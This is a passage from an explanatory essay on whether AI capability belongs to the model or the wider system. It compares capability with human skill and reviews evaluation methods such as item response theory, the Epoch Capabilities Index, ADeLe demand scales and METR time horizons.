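For example, a harness might copy a whole table into the context when the model needs only one column. A model that can write and run code can extract the column itself, so the model, rather than the harness, chooses what enters the context. Models increasingly manage their own memory too. Anthropic gave its models a folder for notes while they played a Pokémon game. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, including two nearly identical ones about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its failures,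 and had won three gym badges.

Anthropic sells these models, and the Pokémon comparison is an anecdote, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a Harness-Bench benchmark finding that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness.

Zhang and colleagues answer that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved. Developers have redesigned the components of their harnesses instead of removing them, and better harnesses still raise the scores of frontier models. They add that no improvement in a model can replace feedback the model never receives.

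They cite Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* as one source for the trend, which supports both sides. Anthropic expects harnesses to keep evolving, but it also reports that one of its own fixes became "dead weight". The company had added resets that cleared the context because Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it was running out of context. Opus 4.5 didn't have that problem, so it didn't need the resets.

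Both sides are right about different parts of the harness's work. Something outside the model must always run the tools and send back the results, because the model can't see them otherwise. But a better model can take over other parts of the work, such as choosing what to remember or when to retry.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a range of ways to divide this work. At one end, the harness performs every critical step and the model fills in a template, which hides the differences between models. At the other end, the model does everything, including submitting the finished records. In between, the harness does the mechanical work and the model decides only whether to retry or skip a step after a fault. A score means little unless the reader knows which division produced it. Training can also shift this division, and *Harness-Zero* (2026) proposes distilling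 improvements found in a harness into the model.

### What the view implies for auditing

If capability belongs to the system, an assessment applies only to the setup the auditors tested. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to change a system's affordances, which include its tools, its guardrails and how widely it is available. They also call for a new audit when a retrieval database changes, and say a new system prompt may warrant one. A model that has already passed its tests would need a new assessment if it were given web access, even though its weights would be the same. A legal threshold based only on training computation would not cover this change.

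Nobody can test every possible set of affordances, so someone who holds the stable-property view cannot avoid this work by testing the model once, with generous tools and prompts, and treating later additions as already covered. Sharkey and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can show that a system has an absolute capability but can never conclusively show that it lacks one.

Repeating a full audit after every small change would be very expensive, since developers often adjust prompts and tools. Sharkey and colleagues want auditing to be proportional to the system's capabilities and affordances. They also recommend releasing a system in stages, first to trusted evaluators and later to the public, so that problems can be found while few people have access.

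Testing the finished product as a whole may reveal a bad outcome without showing which component caused it. Neumann and Singh's *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* gives the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that he is feeling overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then responds to the supposed crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. A test of the language model alone would miss this problem, and the companies that supply the components usually see only their own. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to trace how components affect one another, in addition to testing the model.

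Auditing is harder for agents that find and choose their own tools during a task, because the combination of model and tools may not exist until the agent is running. Auditors would have to assess what the agent could do with the tools it could obtain as well as those it starts with.

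## The view that capability resembles human skill: productive, expandable and social

*What is Skill?* (Green, 2011) defines human skill as productive, expandable and social. Green proposed this definition because economists, sociologists and psychologists often seemed to mean different things by the word. His definition makes worth part of skill, whereas an auditor can establish that a coding agent repairs a login program without asking what the repair is worth.

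### Productive: skill creates value

By this definition, an amateur's ability to volley a tennis ball is not a skill, unless value includes the satisfaction of playing a good shot. But nearly all paid work uses qualities that people have developed, so Green thinks almost no job should be called unskilled.

Tying skill to value also gives skill a moral side. Green asks who would want a skilful murderer, and notes that a pacifist may see a great soldier's skills as an affliction. He concludes that skills can have negative value. Prisoners gain such skills when they learn criminal techniques from one another, so a policy that discourages this learning is as much a skills policy as a training scheme is.

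A skill may also be worth more to the people who profit from it than to society. If an advertiser persuades a thousand customers to switch from one brand of soap to an identical one, her employer gains what a rival loses. Green calls such skills positional, because they change who ranks above whom. Care work, by contrast, is often worth more than its price, since it meets needs that the wage doesn't measure.

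People sometimes disagree about whether a quality is a skill. For example, psychologists have linked "boredom coping skills" to greater well-being among workers in monotonous jobs. An employer might gladly teach these skills, but a union might prefer to teach workers how to resist the conditions that make the job dull.

### Expandable: training enhances skill

Height can raise a person's earnings, but Green doesn't count it as a skill because no training or other investment makes anyone taller. He accepts that people differ in talent and that training won't bring everyone to the same level. The requirement that skills be expandable excludes few qualities in practice, since people can improve most of what makes them useful at work.

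Neoclassical economics, the mainstream theory built on individual choice and markets, treats this improvement as an investment. Skill is part of a person's human capital, which is the present value of what she can expect to earn. Suppose a course would raise her pay by £1,000 a year for three years, starting a year from now, and she discounts future money at 5% a year. To her the course is worth

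1,000/1.05 + 1,000/1.05² + 1,000/1.05³ ≈ £2,723

so she should take it if it costs less than that. When many employers would pay for what she learns, the theory predicts that she will bear the cost herself, provided the market is competitive and she can borrow. When the training is useful only at her present firm, she and the firm share the cost.

### Social: how people acquire skills, and who counts as skilled

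Green thinks this calculation leaves out too much. A person's class, friends and finances affect which courses she considers and what she expects from them, and her workplace affects how much she learns. Earnings are also an unreliable measure of skill, because power and imperfect markets can make pay differ from the value of the work.

Sociologists look for skill in the work itself, and most equate it with the complexity of tasks. Spenner (1990), in *Skill*, reports an emerging consensus that skill has two dimensions, complexity and the worker's control over the job. Complexity is hard to measure, partly because practice can make a very complex task feel easy.

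An occupation can also appear more skilled than it is. Vesely, in the encyclopedia entry *Skill*, explains that a profession may restrict entry, demand long training and adopt a language outsiders don't understand, as medicine did with Latin. Sociologists call this social closure. It lets members charge more and persuades the public that the work takes exceptional knowledge. British print workers, who were nearly all men, kept their skilled status and high pay long after electronic technology could have replaced linotype, the older typesetting method. According to Green, they lost that status and pay only when the industry reorganised and relocated.

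Employers and the public see jobs held mostly by women as low-skilled, which seems to justify low pay. Low pay then reinforces the impression that the work takes little skill. Findlay's *Skills and the social value of work* describes a study of early-years workers who received too little credit for educating children because people saw their jobs mainly as care. Many people also regard caring as something women do naturally, which hides the learning it takes.

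Psychologists offer a way to check these labels. They divide competence into skills, knowledge and attitudes, and have experts grade jobs by the competence each one needs. Their definition of skill is narrower than that of economists, who include anything that makes a worker more productive. Employers who complain of a skills shortage often mean that they can't find conscientious and reliable people.

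Green holds that skills are social but rooted in objective processes that researchers can measure, and he warns against a "morass of relativism". An early-years worker does the same work whether or not her employer appreciates it, so a close study of what her job involves can show that the job's skill label is wrong.

### Is skill in the person or in the setting?

*What is skill?* (Attewell, 1990) attributes some of sociology's long disputes to four approaches that use different notions of skill. Positivists treat skill as an objective attribute and, as Vesely explains, rank abstract thinking highest. Ethnomethodologists, who study how people manage everyday activities, reply that even walking or holding a conversation requires intricate coordination of perception, movement and decision. They see having to think about an activity as a sign that a person hasn't finished learning it.

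The remaining two approaches are Weberian and Marxist. Green traces the criticism of occupational monopolies partly to Max Weber, so social closure belongs to the Weberian tradition. Marxists such as Harry Braverman have argued that employers mechanise work to reduce the skill it requires and gain control over workers.

These approaches would lead to different tests for AI. A positivist might be impressed by a model that solves competition mathematics, while an ethnomethodologist might want to see it handle an office conversation with unstated rules. However, the idea that thinking about a task shows incomplete learning fits AI models poorly, since they often do better when they write out intermediate steps.

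The psychologist Kurt Fischer argued that skill depends partly on things outside the person. Lancaster University's *Skill (specific)* summarises his theory as saying that skills are "properties of persons-in-contexts" rather than attributes of individual children. ASCD's *Webs of Skill* (2001), an article for teachers that draws on the work of Fischer's research group at Harvard, gives the example of a seven-year-old called Scott. He can read "black" and "waffle" but struggles to sound them out or find rhymes for them. He does both perfectly when his teacher prompts him, but struggles again a few minutes after she stops.

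Fischer's group describes two upper limits on each learner's skill. The functional level is the best a learner can do with little support, and the optimal level is the best she can do when a person or the setting prompts the key parts of the task. For example, Jill, a fifteen-year-old, can explain how multiplication relates to addition while her teacher supplies the main ideas, but cannot do so shortly afterwards without that help. Her test result therefore depends on whether the question contains such prompts.

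The optimal level resembles the best performance that AI evaluators try to bring out of a model with prompts and tools. But a school wants to raise the functional level, so that Scott can eventually rhyme words and sound them out without his teacher's prompts. A company can give a model the same prompt every time and may not care how well the model would do without that prompt.

Other researchers disagree about whether skill belongs to the person. *Ubiquitous skill opens opportunities for talent and expertise development* describes skill as a relationship between a performer and the possibilities for action in a setting. *Extended Skill Learning* finds a tension between using "skill" to mean a property of an animal's body and using it to mean an activity that spans the animal and its environment. So comparing AI capability to skill doesn't settle whether the capability belongs to the model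 or to the whole system.

### Extending the three features to AI

Green defines skill as a personal quality, and an AI model isn't a person, so applying his account to AI extends it beyond what he claims.

Some researchers take the more limited step of using lists of human skills to describe models. Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, tested four language models on 263 text tasks covering all 35 skills in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They say their index measures performance on text versions of these skills, not whole jobs. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) sorts model capabilities into 14 domains and 91 subskills, and cautions that a label taken from human psychology doesn't imply that a model has the human experience or mechanism.

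Evidence also suggests that human skills predict only part of what AI will affect. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compared the importance of ten basic O\*NET skills in each occupation with two estimates of the occupation's exposure to AI, one from simulations and one from a rubric. With a moderate threshold for exposure, the skills explained a similar share of the variation in both estimates, about 72% for the simulations. With a high threshold, they explained 53% of the variation in the rubric estimates but less than 9% in the simulation estimates. Knowing that a job involves a lot of writing may therefore help predict some exposure, but whether it predicts high exposure depends on how exposure is estimated.

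Rodrigues, Fernández-Macías and Sostero (2021) define skills more simply, as the ability to perform tasks. This definition is easier to extend to AI, since a model could have that ability whether or not the tasks are worth doing. But it makes "skill" little more than another word for capability, so comparing capability with skill is more informative when skill is defined by Green's three features.

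AI capability resembles human skill in being **productive**, meaning that its use can create value. A model that translates contracts for a company creates value, while one that wins an unfamiliar puzzle game may create none, although the same abilities could be useful elsewhere. Capabilities, like skills, can also have negative value. An ability to find flaws in software helps a firm that repairs them, but harms a firm when a thief uses it to break into the firm's systems. Tests for dangerous capabilities are therefore partly tests for what Green would call negative skills.

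AI can also have positional skills. One job applicant may get ahead by using a model to improve her cover letter. If every applicant does the same, all the letters may improve while the ranking of the candidates stays much the same. A test that scored the letters would show a large improvement, but the benefit to society might be small.

Defining skill by value is a problem because value can change when ability doesn't. If demand for translation collapsed overnight, a model would still translate as well as it did the day before. Green can reply that a skill only has to be capable of producing value, and he recognises that workers may have skills their jobs don't use. But this reply implies that something in the worker stays the same when the use changes, which is what defenders of the stable-property view say about models.

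Expandability is the easiest feature of human skill to extend to AI models, because training clearly improves what they can do. But a model's abilities may be expandable for its developer and not for a customer who rents access, since she may have no way to change the weights. She can still improve the prompts and tools or train her staff. Workers also learn by doing their jobs, whereas a model with fixed weights carries forward only the notes its harness has saved from earlier tasks.

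On this view, capability is social. A model learns from text that people wrote and, in some post-training, from people's judgements of its answers. People also decide which tasks to test and what to pay for the results. The history of women's work suggests how these decisions could go wrong. If a job description for an early-years worker leaves out most of the skill in caring for children, a test based on it will too, and a model could pass while being unable to do much of the job.

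The warning against relativism applies here too. The accuracy of a model's translations doesn't depend on whether people call the model an expert or how much their society values translation.

Comparing capability to skill would also change how people distinguish it from propensity. An employer who counts reliability as part of skill would call Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' biased staff-allocation system less skilled, even though it can find the best allocation. If "capability" also included reliability, evaluators would need another word for what the system could do without its bias.

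### Where the likeness fails

A surgeon can work in only one operating theatre at a time, and anyone who wants to match her must train for years. A model's owner can copy its weights and run as many copies as the available chips allow. Copying weakens the link between skill and price. In the economic theory Green describes, a competitive market pays skilled workers what the least productive worker worth employing adds. If cheap copies of a good translator became available, the price of a translation could fall a long way even though each translation was as useful as before. Revenue would then be an even poorer measure of a model's skill than wages are of a person's. The skill could remain scarce, though, because chips are limited and an owner can restrict access.

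Models don't bargain over wages either, so they can't protect their own status as the printers did. But a developer gains when customers believe its model matches an expert, and workers whose jobs are at risk may gain when customers doubt it. Whether a model is called "skilled" can therefore still be part of a power struggle between people.

Human learners also need a reason to train, and they may lack the money or encouragement. A model's owner decides what to train it on, pays for the training and keeps the returns. Green reports that critics of human capital theory object that it treats skill as a thing to acquire, like other capital, and so overlooks the worker's place in society. This objection is much weaker when applied to AI, because a company can acquire a model. The neoclassical theory may therefore describe investment in AI better than investment in people, even if competitors,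 customers and laws influence what the owner chooses.

### What the view predicts

If AI capability resembles human skill, a high test score is weak evidence of capability when nobody uses the model. The score shows that the model succeeded on the test's tasks, but not that those tasks are worth doing or that anyone can fit the results into their work. Lack of use doesn't prove that the model has no valuable skill, though, because it might have one that nobody has found a use for.

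The view also predicts that the same model will be worth more in some workplaces than in others. Green says that management strategy and relations at work affect how well organisations use people's skills. Findlay describes a hospital where robots took over the picking and packing of drugs. The hospital moved pharmacy staff towards work with patients, which gave most of those staff better jobs. Another hospital could buy the same robots and cut its staff instead. The robots would pick drugs equally well in both hospitals, but patients would gain more in the first.

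Warhurst and Luchinskaya (2018) observe in *Skills Utilisation* that European governments' skills strategies have typically focused on increasing the supply and stock of skills. A company that keeps buying better models without reorganising its work is following a similar strategy, and if AI capability resembles human skill, the company has reason to expect disappointing returns.

A defender of the stable-property view could accept all this and say that the model's capability is the same everywhere and only the conditions differ. As with harnesses, it matters more whether the ranking of models changes. If the ranking differed between two law firms that handle the same kinds of cases, they could not both use a single test score to decide which model to buy. Comparing a model to a skilled worker would add little to the test results, however, if the higher-scoring model were more valuable at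 nearly every firm. Trials that compare people's results with different models, in more than one workplace, could show which is closer to the truth.

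## What tests of capability measure

A test gives evaluators a record of successes and failures. They have to make assumptions to turn that record into a claim about what a model can do, and stronger claims need more assumptions. The simplest method averages the results. Item response theory uses the results to estimate a hidden ability, and demand scales split that ability into several. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, expresses ability as a time horizon, measured in hours of human work.

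### Benchmark averages

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that this average gives almost no information about any single problem. Used as a prediction, it gives the model the same 79.8% chance of solving a very easy problem as a very hard one. The average is also a poor guide to the model's performance on other mathematics tests.

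Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to see how benchmark designers deal with it. They warn that a weak link between a benchmark's tasks and the ability in its name can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misdirected research. They also offer designers a checklist.

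Psychologists have long checked this link in two ways, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both to fifty-six AI benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). A benchmark that its designers call a reasoning test would fail both checks if it ranked a group of models exactly as a vocabulary test does but quite differently from another reasoning benchmark.

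A model can score poorly on a test for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop* describes engineers who continued a model's pretraining and saw its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fall by almost half, to 25.14. The model could still reason well, and it often gave the right answer, but then it kept writing because the extra training had left out the signal that teaches a model when to end a text. The engineers restored the signal without changing the training data, and the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the extra training. Someone who took the low score as a sign of weak reasoning would have looked for more reasoning data instead.

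A score can also be too high because of contamination, which occurs when test questions or close copies of them appear in the training data. The model may then answer from memory. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30% of a benchmark and can solve half of the remaining questions. It scores 30% + 35% = 65%, but would get only about 50% on new questions of the same kind. The score alone doesn't show whether the model solved 65% of the questions or had memorised some of the answers.

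Zhou and colleagues describe two common ways to change how hard a benchmark is without changing the ability it tests. One is to combine several easy tasks into one question. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, so it looks much worse at adding when a benchmark marks the ten as one question. The other is to make the questions multiple-choice. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 62.5% with four options per question, but 50% if it had to write the answers itself.

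When a task has several steps, an early mistake can look like a lack of the ability needed for the last step. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) divided ten tasks about images and videos into 46 smaller ones, and tested 12 frontier models with and without the correct answers to the earlier steps in the prompt. On the tasks they class as cognitive, the correct answers raised accuracy from 41% to 72%, so a low score on a "reasoning" task may reflect a failure to see what is in the picture. On spatial and temporal tasks, the models still made nearly three quarters of their original errors when given the correct answers to earlier steps.

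However, wrong answers to the earlier steps also improved 10 of the 12 models' results on cognitive tasks. Some of the gain may therefore come from seeing the problem laid out in steps rather than from having the early mistakes corrected.

Taken literally, a benchmark average describes how one arrangement of model and software did on one set of questions. People who hold any of the three views can accept that description. They disagree when someone treats the average as a measure of the model. Voudouris and colleagues raise the first obstacle to this, which is that the average depends on which questions the designer happened to include.

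### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory was developed for human examinations, in which students may sit papers of different difficulty and still need comparable marks. It uses the ability formula that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues start from, which written out in full is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Again θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is the sharpness of the curve, while exp is the exponential function. With a = 1, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one unit below it 27% of the time. With a = 3, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 95% of the time.

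An evaluator can't observe a model's ability (θ) or a question's difficulty (b) directly, but can estimate both by using a computer to find the values that make the test results most probable. This separates the models' ability from the questions' difficulty, which an average score mixes together.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this idea to combine many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. The difficulty Epoch faced is that old models and new ones have often taken different tests, because nobody runs a benchmark for long after the best models have mastered it. But if the tests overlap a little, the formula can link them. These invented scores show how:

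| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Benchmark Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | not tested | 73% | 27% |

If a = 1 for every benchmark and model A's ability is set at 0, A's score of 50% on Y means that Y has a difficulty of 0, and its 88% on X means that X has a difficulty of −2. Model B's 73% on Y puts its ability at 1, so its 27% on Z puts the difficulty of Z at 2. Although Y is the only benchmark both models took, the formula predicts that A would score about 12% on Z and B about 95% on X. Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that fit them best.

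The starting point of 0 was arbitrary. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change any predictions, and neither would stretching the scale and adjusting a to match. Epoch therefore has to set the scale itself, which it does by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI. A model with 170 points would be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 30°C isn't twice as hot as 15°C.

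*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that estimated ability rose in a roughly straight line over time, even though the method doesn't use dates. Epoch AI's later *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In September 2026, Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* gave that model 167 points, and a data insight from the same month estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Whether the line is straight depends partly on the formula's S-shaped curve, since a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others.

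A single score can also hide differences in what models do well. Epoch's data cover coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing. If models that improve at one of these tend to improve at all of them, combining the results loses little information. But a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at writing may get the same score as one with the opposite strengths, even though the two would not be equally useful to a newspaper or an engineering firm.

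*Messier* (2026) collects records of agents' work on many benchmarks. For its ranking, it keeps only the highest-scoring harness for each model on each benchmark, then fits a simpler version of the formula, with *a* the same for every task. The resulting ranking agrees with Epoch's for 74 models. This selection is a reasonable way to compare models at their best, but it removes differences between harnesses from the data, so the agreement between the rankings can't show that ability is independent of the harness.

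An evaluator could account for harnesses by giving each one a bonus h, replacing θ − b with θ + h − b. A good harness would then raise every model's score, but the models would stay in the same order under every harness. The formula therefore cannot represent cases where the better model depends on the harness. Perrier describes the general requirement that, for a scale to represent "at least as capable as", the order of the numbers must match the relation among the systems. If the system view is right, this requirement will often not be met.

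### Demand scales

Because item response theory infers difficulty from the models' results, adding new models to the data can change the estimates for old ones. Zhou and colleagues, whose work later appeared in *Nature*, avoid this by rating each question before any model attempts it. They call the rated set ADeLe, for annotated demand levels.

One method rates questions using 18 rubrics, each with a scale from 0 (the question doesn't need this at all) to 5 or above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it, which can also make it harder. For example, a well-known puzzle that asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.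 A further number records how hard the answer is to guess.

Rating thousands of questions by hand would be expensive, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. This shows that people can understand the rubrics, but it doesn't show that a level 4 question is hard for a model for the same reasons it is hard for a person. Zhou and colleagues say that human ratings are not the gold standard, and they use predictions as further evidence.

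To measure one ability, researchers can group test questions by how much of that ability each one demands, leaving out any question that demands more of something else. They then plot how often the model succeeds at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, this method gave 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

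The model averaged 62% on those science questions. If someone added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions to the test, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level of difficulty would not change. Measuring ability this way avoids the main objection to averages, which is that they depend on the mix of questions. The method also follows most of the three-step procedure that Voudouris and colleagues recommend.

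Ability scores work less well at the top of the scale. The battery contains few very hard questions, and the best models still answer many of those correctly, so their success rates never fall to zero within the data. To bring the fitted curves down to zero, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point with no successes at level 20 and gave it half the total weight in the fit. An ability score above 5 therefore partly reflects this added point.

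The ratings also show what existing benchmarks require. A civil service examination intended to test logical reasoning also required a good deal of almost every other ability. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time had questions so similar in difficulty that they could hardly separate a good model from a very good one. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web article about the method, notes that the same model can score above 90% on an easy "reasoning" test and below 15% on a hard one. Reports on whether models can reason may therefore disagree only because they are based on tests of different difficulty.

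Ability profiles of 15 models showed that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that write out a chain of thought did better at logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and modelling other minds, though the tests had only about 300 questions on modelling other minds.

### How well demand scales predict success

To test their predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each model, which is a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained it on the demand ratings of each question and whether the model had succeeded.

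The study measured the program's predictions with a number called AUROC. This is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. A perfect program scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5. A program that uses only the model's average also scores 0.5, because it gives every question the same probability.

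Averaged over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones, the random forest's AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to predict success from the text of the questions. Its AUROC was also 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. For each model, it needed 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the random forest needed four seconds on an ordinary processor.

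These results are good, but 0.75 still means that the program ranks one in four such pairs wrongly. The decline on new benchmarks was also mainly in the reasoning models, which are closest to the models people use now. Microsoft's article reports accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure calls for caution because the 2025 preprint gives GPT-4o an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones, and an AUROC is not a percentage of correct predictions.

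The *ADELE technical blog* defends defining a moderate number of basic capabilities in advance, and suggests that humans, animals and machines may share them. The predictions only weakly support that idea, because they come from the random forest rather than the ability profiles, and because Zhou and colleagues report that just six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set. The ratings clearly contain useful information about what makes a question hard, but it is less clear that the model has 18 separate traits corresponding to them.

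The results also do not settle whether capability belongs to the model or to the system. The program learns from a model's record in one setup, answering text questions without tools. If a company gives the model a search engine, questions that require a lot of knowledge may become easy, and the old record will then predict the model's performance poorly.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An ability of 4.3 or an index score of 150 means little to someone who doesn't know the scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring ability in a familiar unit, time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The paper estimated that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives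 a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

The hours in an agent's time horizon measure how big a task is for a person, and METR ignores how long the AI takes. As *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out, a horizon of four hours doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for four hours.

METR's current suite has 228 tasks: 66 software actions that take a person less than a minute, five research-engineering projects, and 157 other tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR measures the time people need for each task. Engineers get the same instructions as the AI, and the same program scores their work. About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times,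 which keeps one slow attempt from dominating. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours, while the arithmetic mean is five.

Failed attempts don't count towards a task's recorded time, so if the people who struggle most tend to give up, that time will be too short for an average engineer. When too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. It does this for 29% of all tasks and for 66 of the 162 tasks (41%) that take longer than a minute.

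METR then fits a curve for each model. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where log without a subscript is the natural logarithm. This is item response theory again, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly its chances fall. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and every doubling of t reduces the odds by the same proportion.

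Claude Opus 4.5 provides an example from history. In late 2025, on METR's old suite, it had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Newer models have much longer horizons, but the arithmetic is the same. The odds of success are 1 at 289 minutes and 4 at 27 minutes, and about 3.42 doublings separate the two lengths. So

β = log 4 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

and each doubling reduces the odds by about a third. A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than 289 minutes, which gives odds of about 2.5 to 1, or a 71% chance of success. For an eight-hour task the curve gives about 43%.

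The gap between 289 and 27 minutes matters to anyone who wants to use such a model. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) draws attention to this gap, and its title suggests another possible curve, in which the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. If that amount were 289 minutes, the model's 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, compared with 27 on METR's curve. Extended further, METR's curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which probably reflects the shape of the curve more than the abilities of Claude Opus 4.5.

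Estimates of a model's time horizon also depend on the tasks and statistical methods used, so they can change even when the model's weights do not. *Time Horizon 1.1* revised Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon to 320 minutes using a new task suite, and a correction by METR in March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

### What the minutes mean

At its 50% horizon, a model often solves some tasks every time and fails others every time, and the time a person needs doesn't reveal which ones. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated runs of the same AI on the same task. If each run were an independent draw from a curve like METR's, all the runs would succeed or all would fail in about 60% of cases, but this happened in 83%. Trying a failed task again would therefore help less than a 50% chance of success suggests.

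Nguyen and Fithian also tested whether difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person, as METR's formula assumes. They fitted a flexible curve instead of a straight line to the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. The curve was close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In this suite, a task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as equal tenfold jumps.

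The flexible models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight-line model on all 12 measures. The correction mainly affects estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and barely changes those for the strongest models.

They also estimated each AI's general ability on the suite without converting it into minutes. After they rescaled these estimates, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved time horizons did. METR may have been measuring general ability at software tasks and labelling it in minutes. If so, the rapid upward trend would still hold, but the minutes would be less literal than they look.

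The link between how long a task takes people and how often AI succeeds at it may also be specific to software. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation when it applied the method to video understanding, and that Mertens and colleagues found little connection across a broad range of economically useful tasks. Ord's general explanation is that some simple spatial tasks are quick for people but hard for AI, while AI could quickly do other work that would take people an extremely long time.

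### Why long tasks defeat the method

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it often fails. The longest tasks in the suite take a person up to 30 hours, and the best models now complete many of the long ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. METR could report only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. The trend lines in *The Customer Is the Builder* follow METR's rule and leave out models above that limit.

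Adding longer tasks would be slow and expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of an engineer's time, and a hundred such tasks would take 16,000 hours, or about eight working years. More people would also fail or give up, so METR would have to use estimates in place of measurements more often.

Even with good timings, nobody knows whether the straight line would continue, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why it should. A month-long project might be hard in new ways because the worker must keep a plan going for weeks. Or it might consist mostly of ordinary steps and be little harder for an AI than a week-long one. If there were a second flat stretch, a modest improvement in ability would lengthen horizons from days to months.

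All of METR's original tasks could be scored automatically, and Ord notes that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Much of the long work people do can't be scored this way. For example, a manager may need months to find out whether a report was any good. A suite of month-long tasks with automatic scoring might therefore be even less typical of human work than the present suite.

Green's definition of skill requires value, which METR's horizon does not measure, although its use of hours of human work may seem to liken capability to skill. A task that takes an engineer eight hours may be worth a great deal or nothing, and it counts the same toward the horizon either way. The measure also depends on how fast the engineers work, since a task becomes "shorter" if METR hires faster ones. In that limited sense, the measure is partly social, even though every AI result comes from an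 automatic scorer.

### Ability is not the only thing that moves the score

A model's score, whether in points or minutes, applies only under the conditions evaluators chose. This is why one model can get two scores on ARC-AGI-3, and why METR could publish three values for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reporting a single score treats ability as separable from the setting.

A model's propensities, or the ways it tends to behave, can also affect its score. In 2026, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push models towards different propensities, such as avoiding risk or answering questions without the necessary knowledge. They found that capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either alone.

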